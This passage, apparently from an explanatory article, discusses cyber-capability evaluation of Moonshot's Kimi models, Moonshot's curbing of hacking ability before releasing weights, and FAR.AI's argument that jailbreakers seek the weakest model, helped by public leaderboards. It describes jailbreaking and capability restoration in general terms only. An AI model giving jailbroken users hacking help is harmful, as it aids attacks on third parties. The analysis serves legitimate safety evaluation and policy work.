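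It is hard to say how many tasks that includes. When the US standards agency NIST evaluated Kimi K3, an earlier model in the series, it had to estimate the model's overall cyber capability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the result was less certain than for other models. Moonshot has since tried to reduce the risk. It announced in October that it had cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If retraining the model doesn't restore that ability, people who jailbreak it will get less help with hacking, however little the jailbreak costs to find.

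The argument also assumes that attackers keep looking until they reach the weakest model. FAR.AI accepts that some will give up or attract attention first. A public leaderboard makes it easier to find out which model is weakest, and an attacker who knows this can skip the failed attempts on the others.
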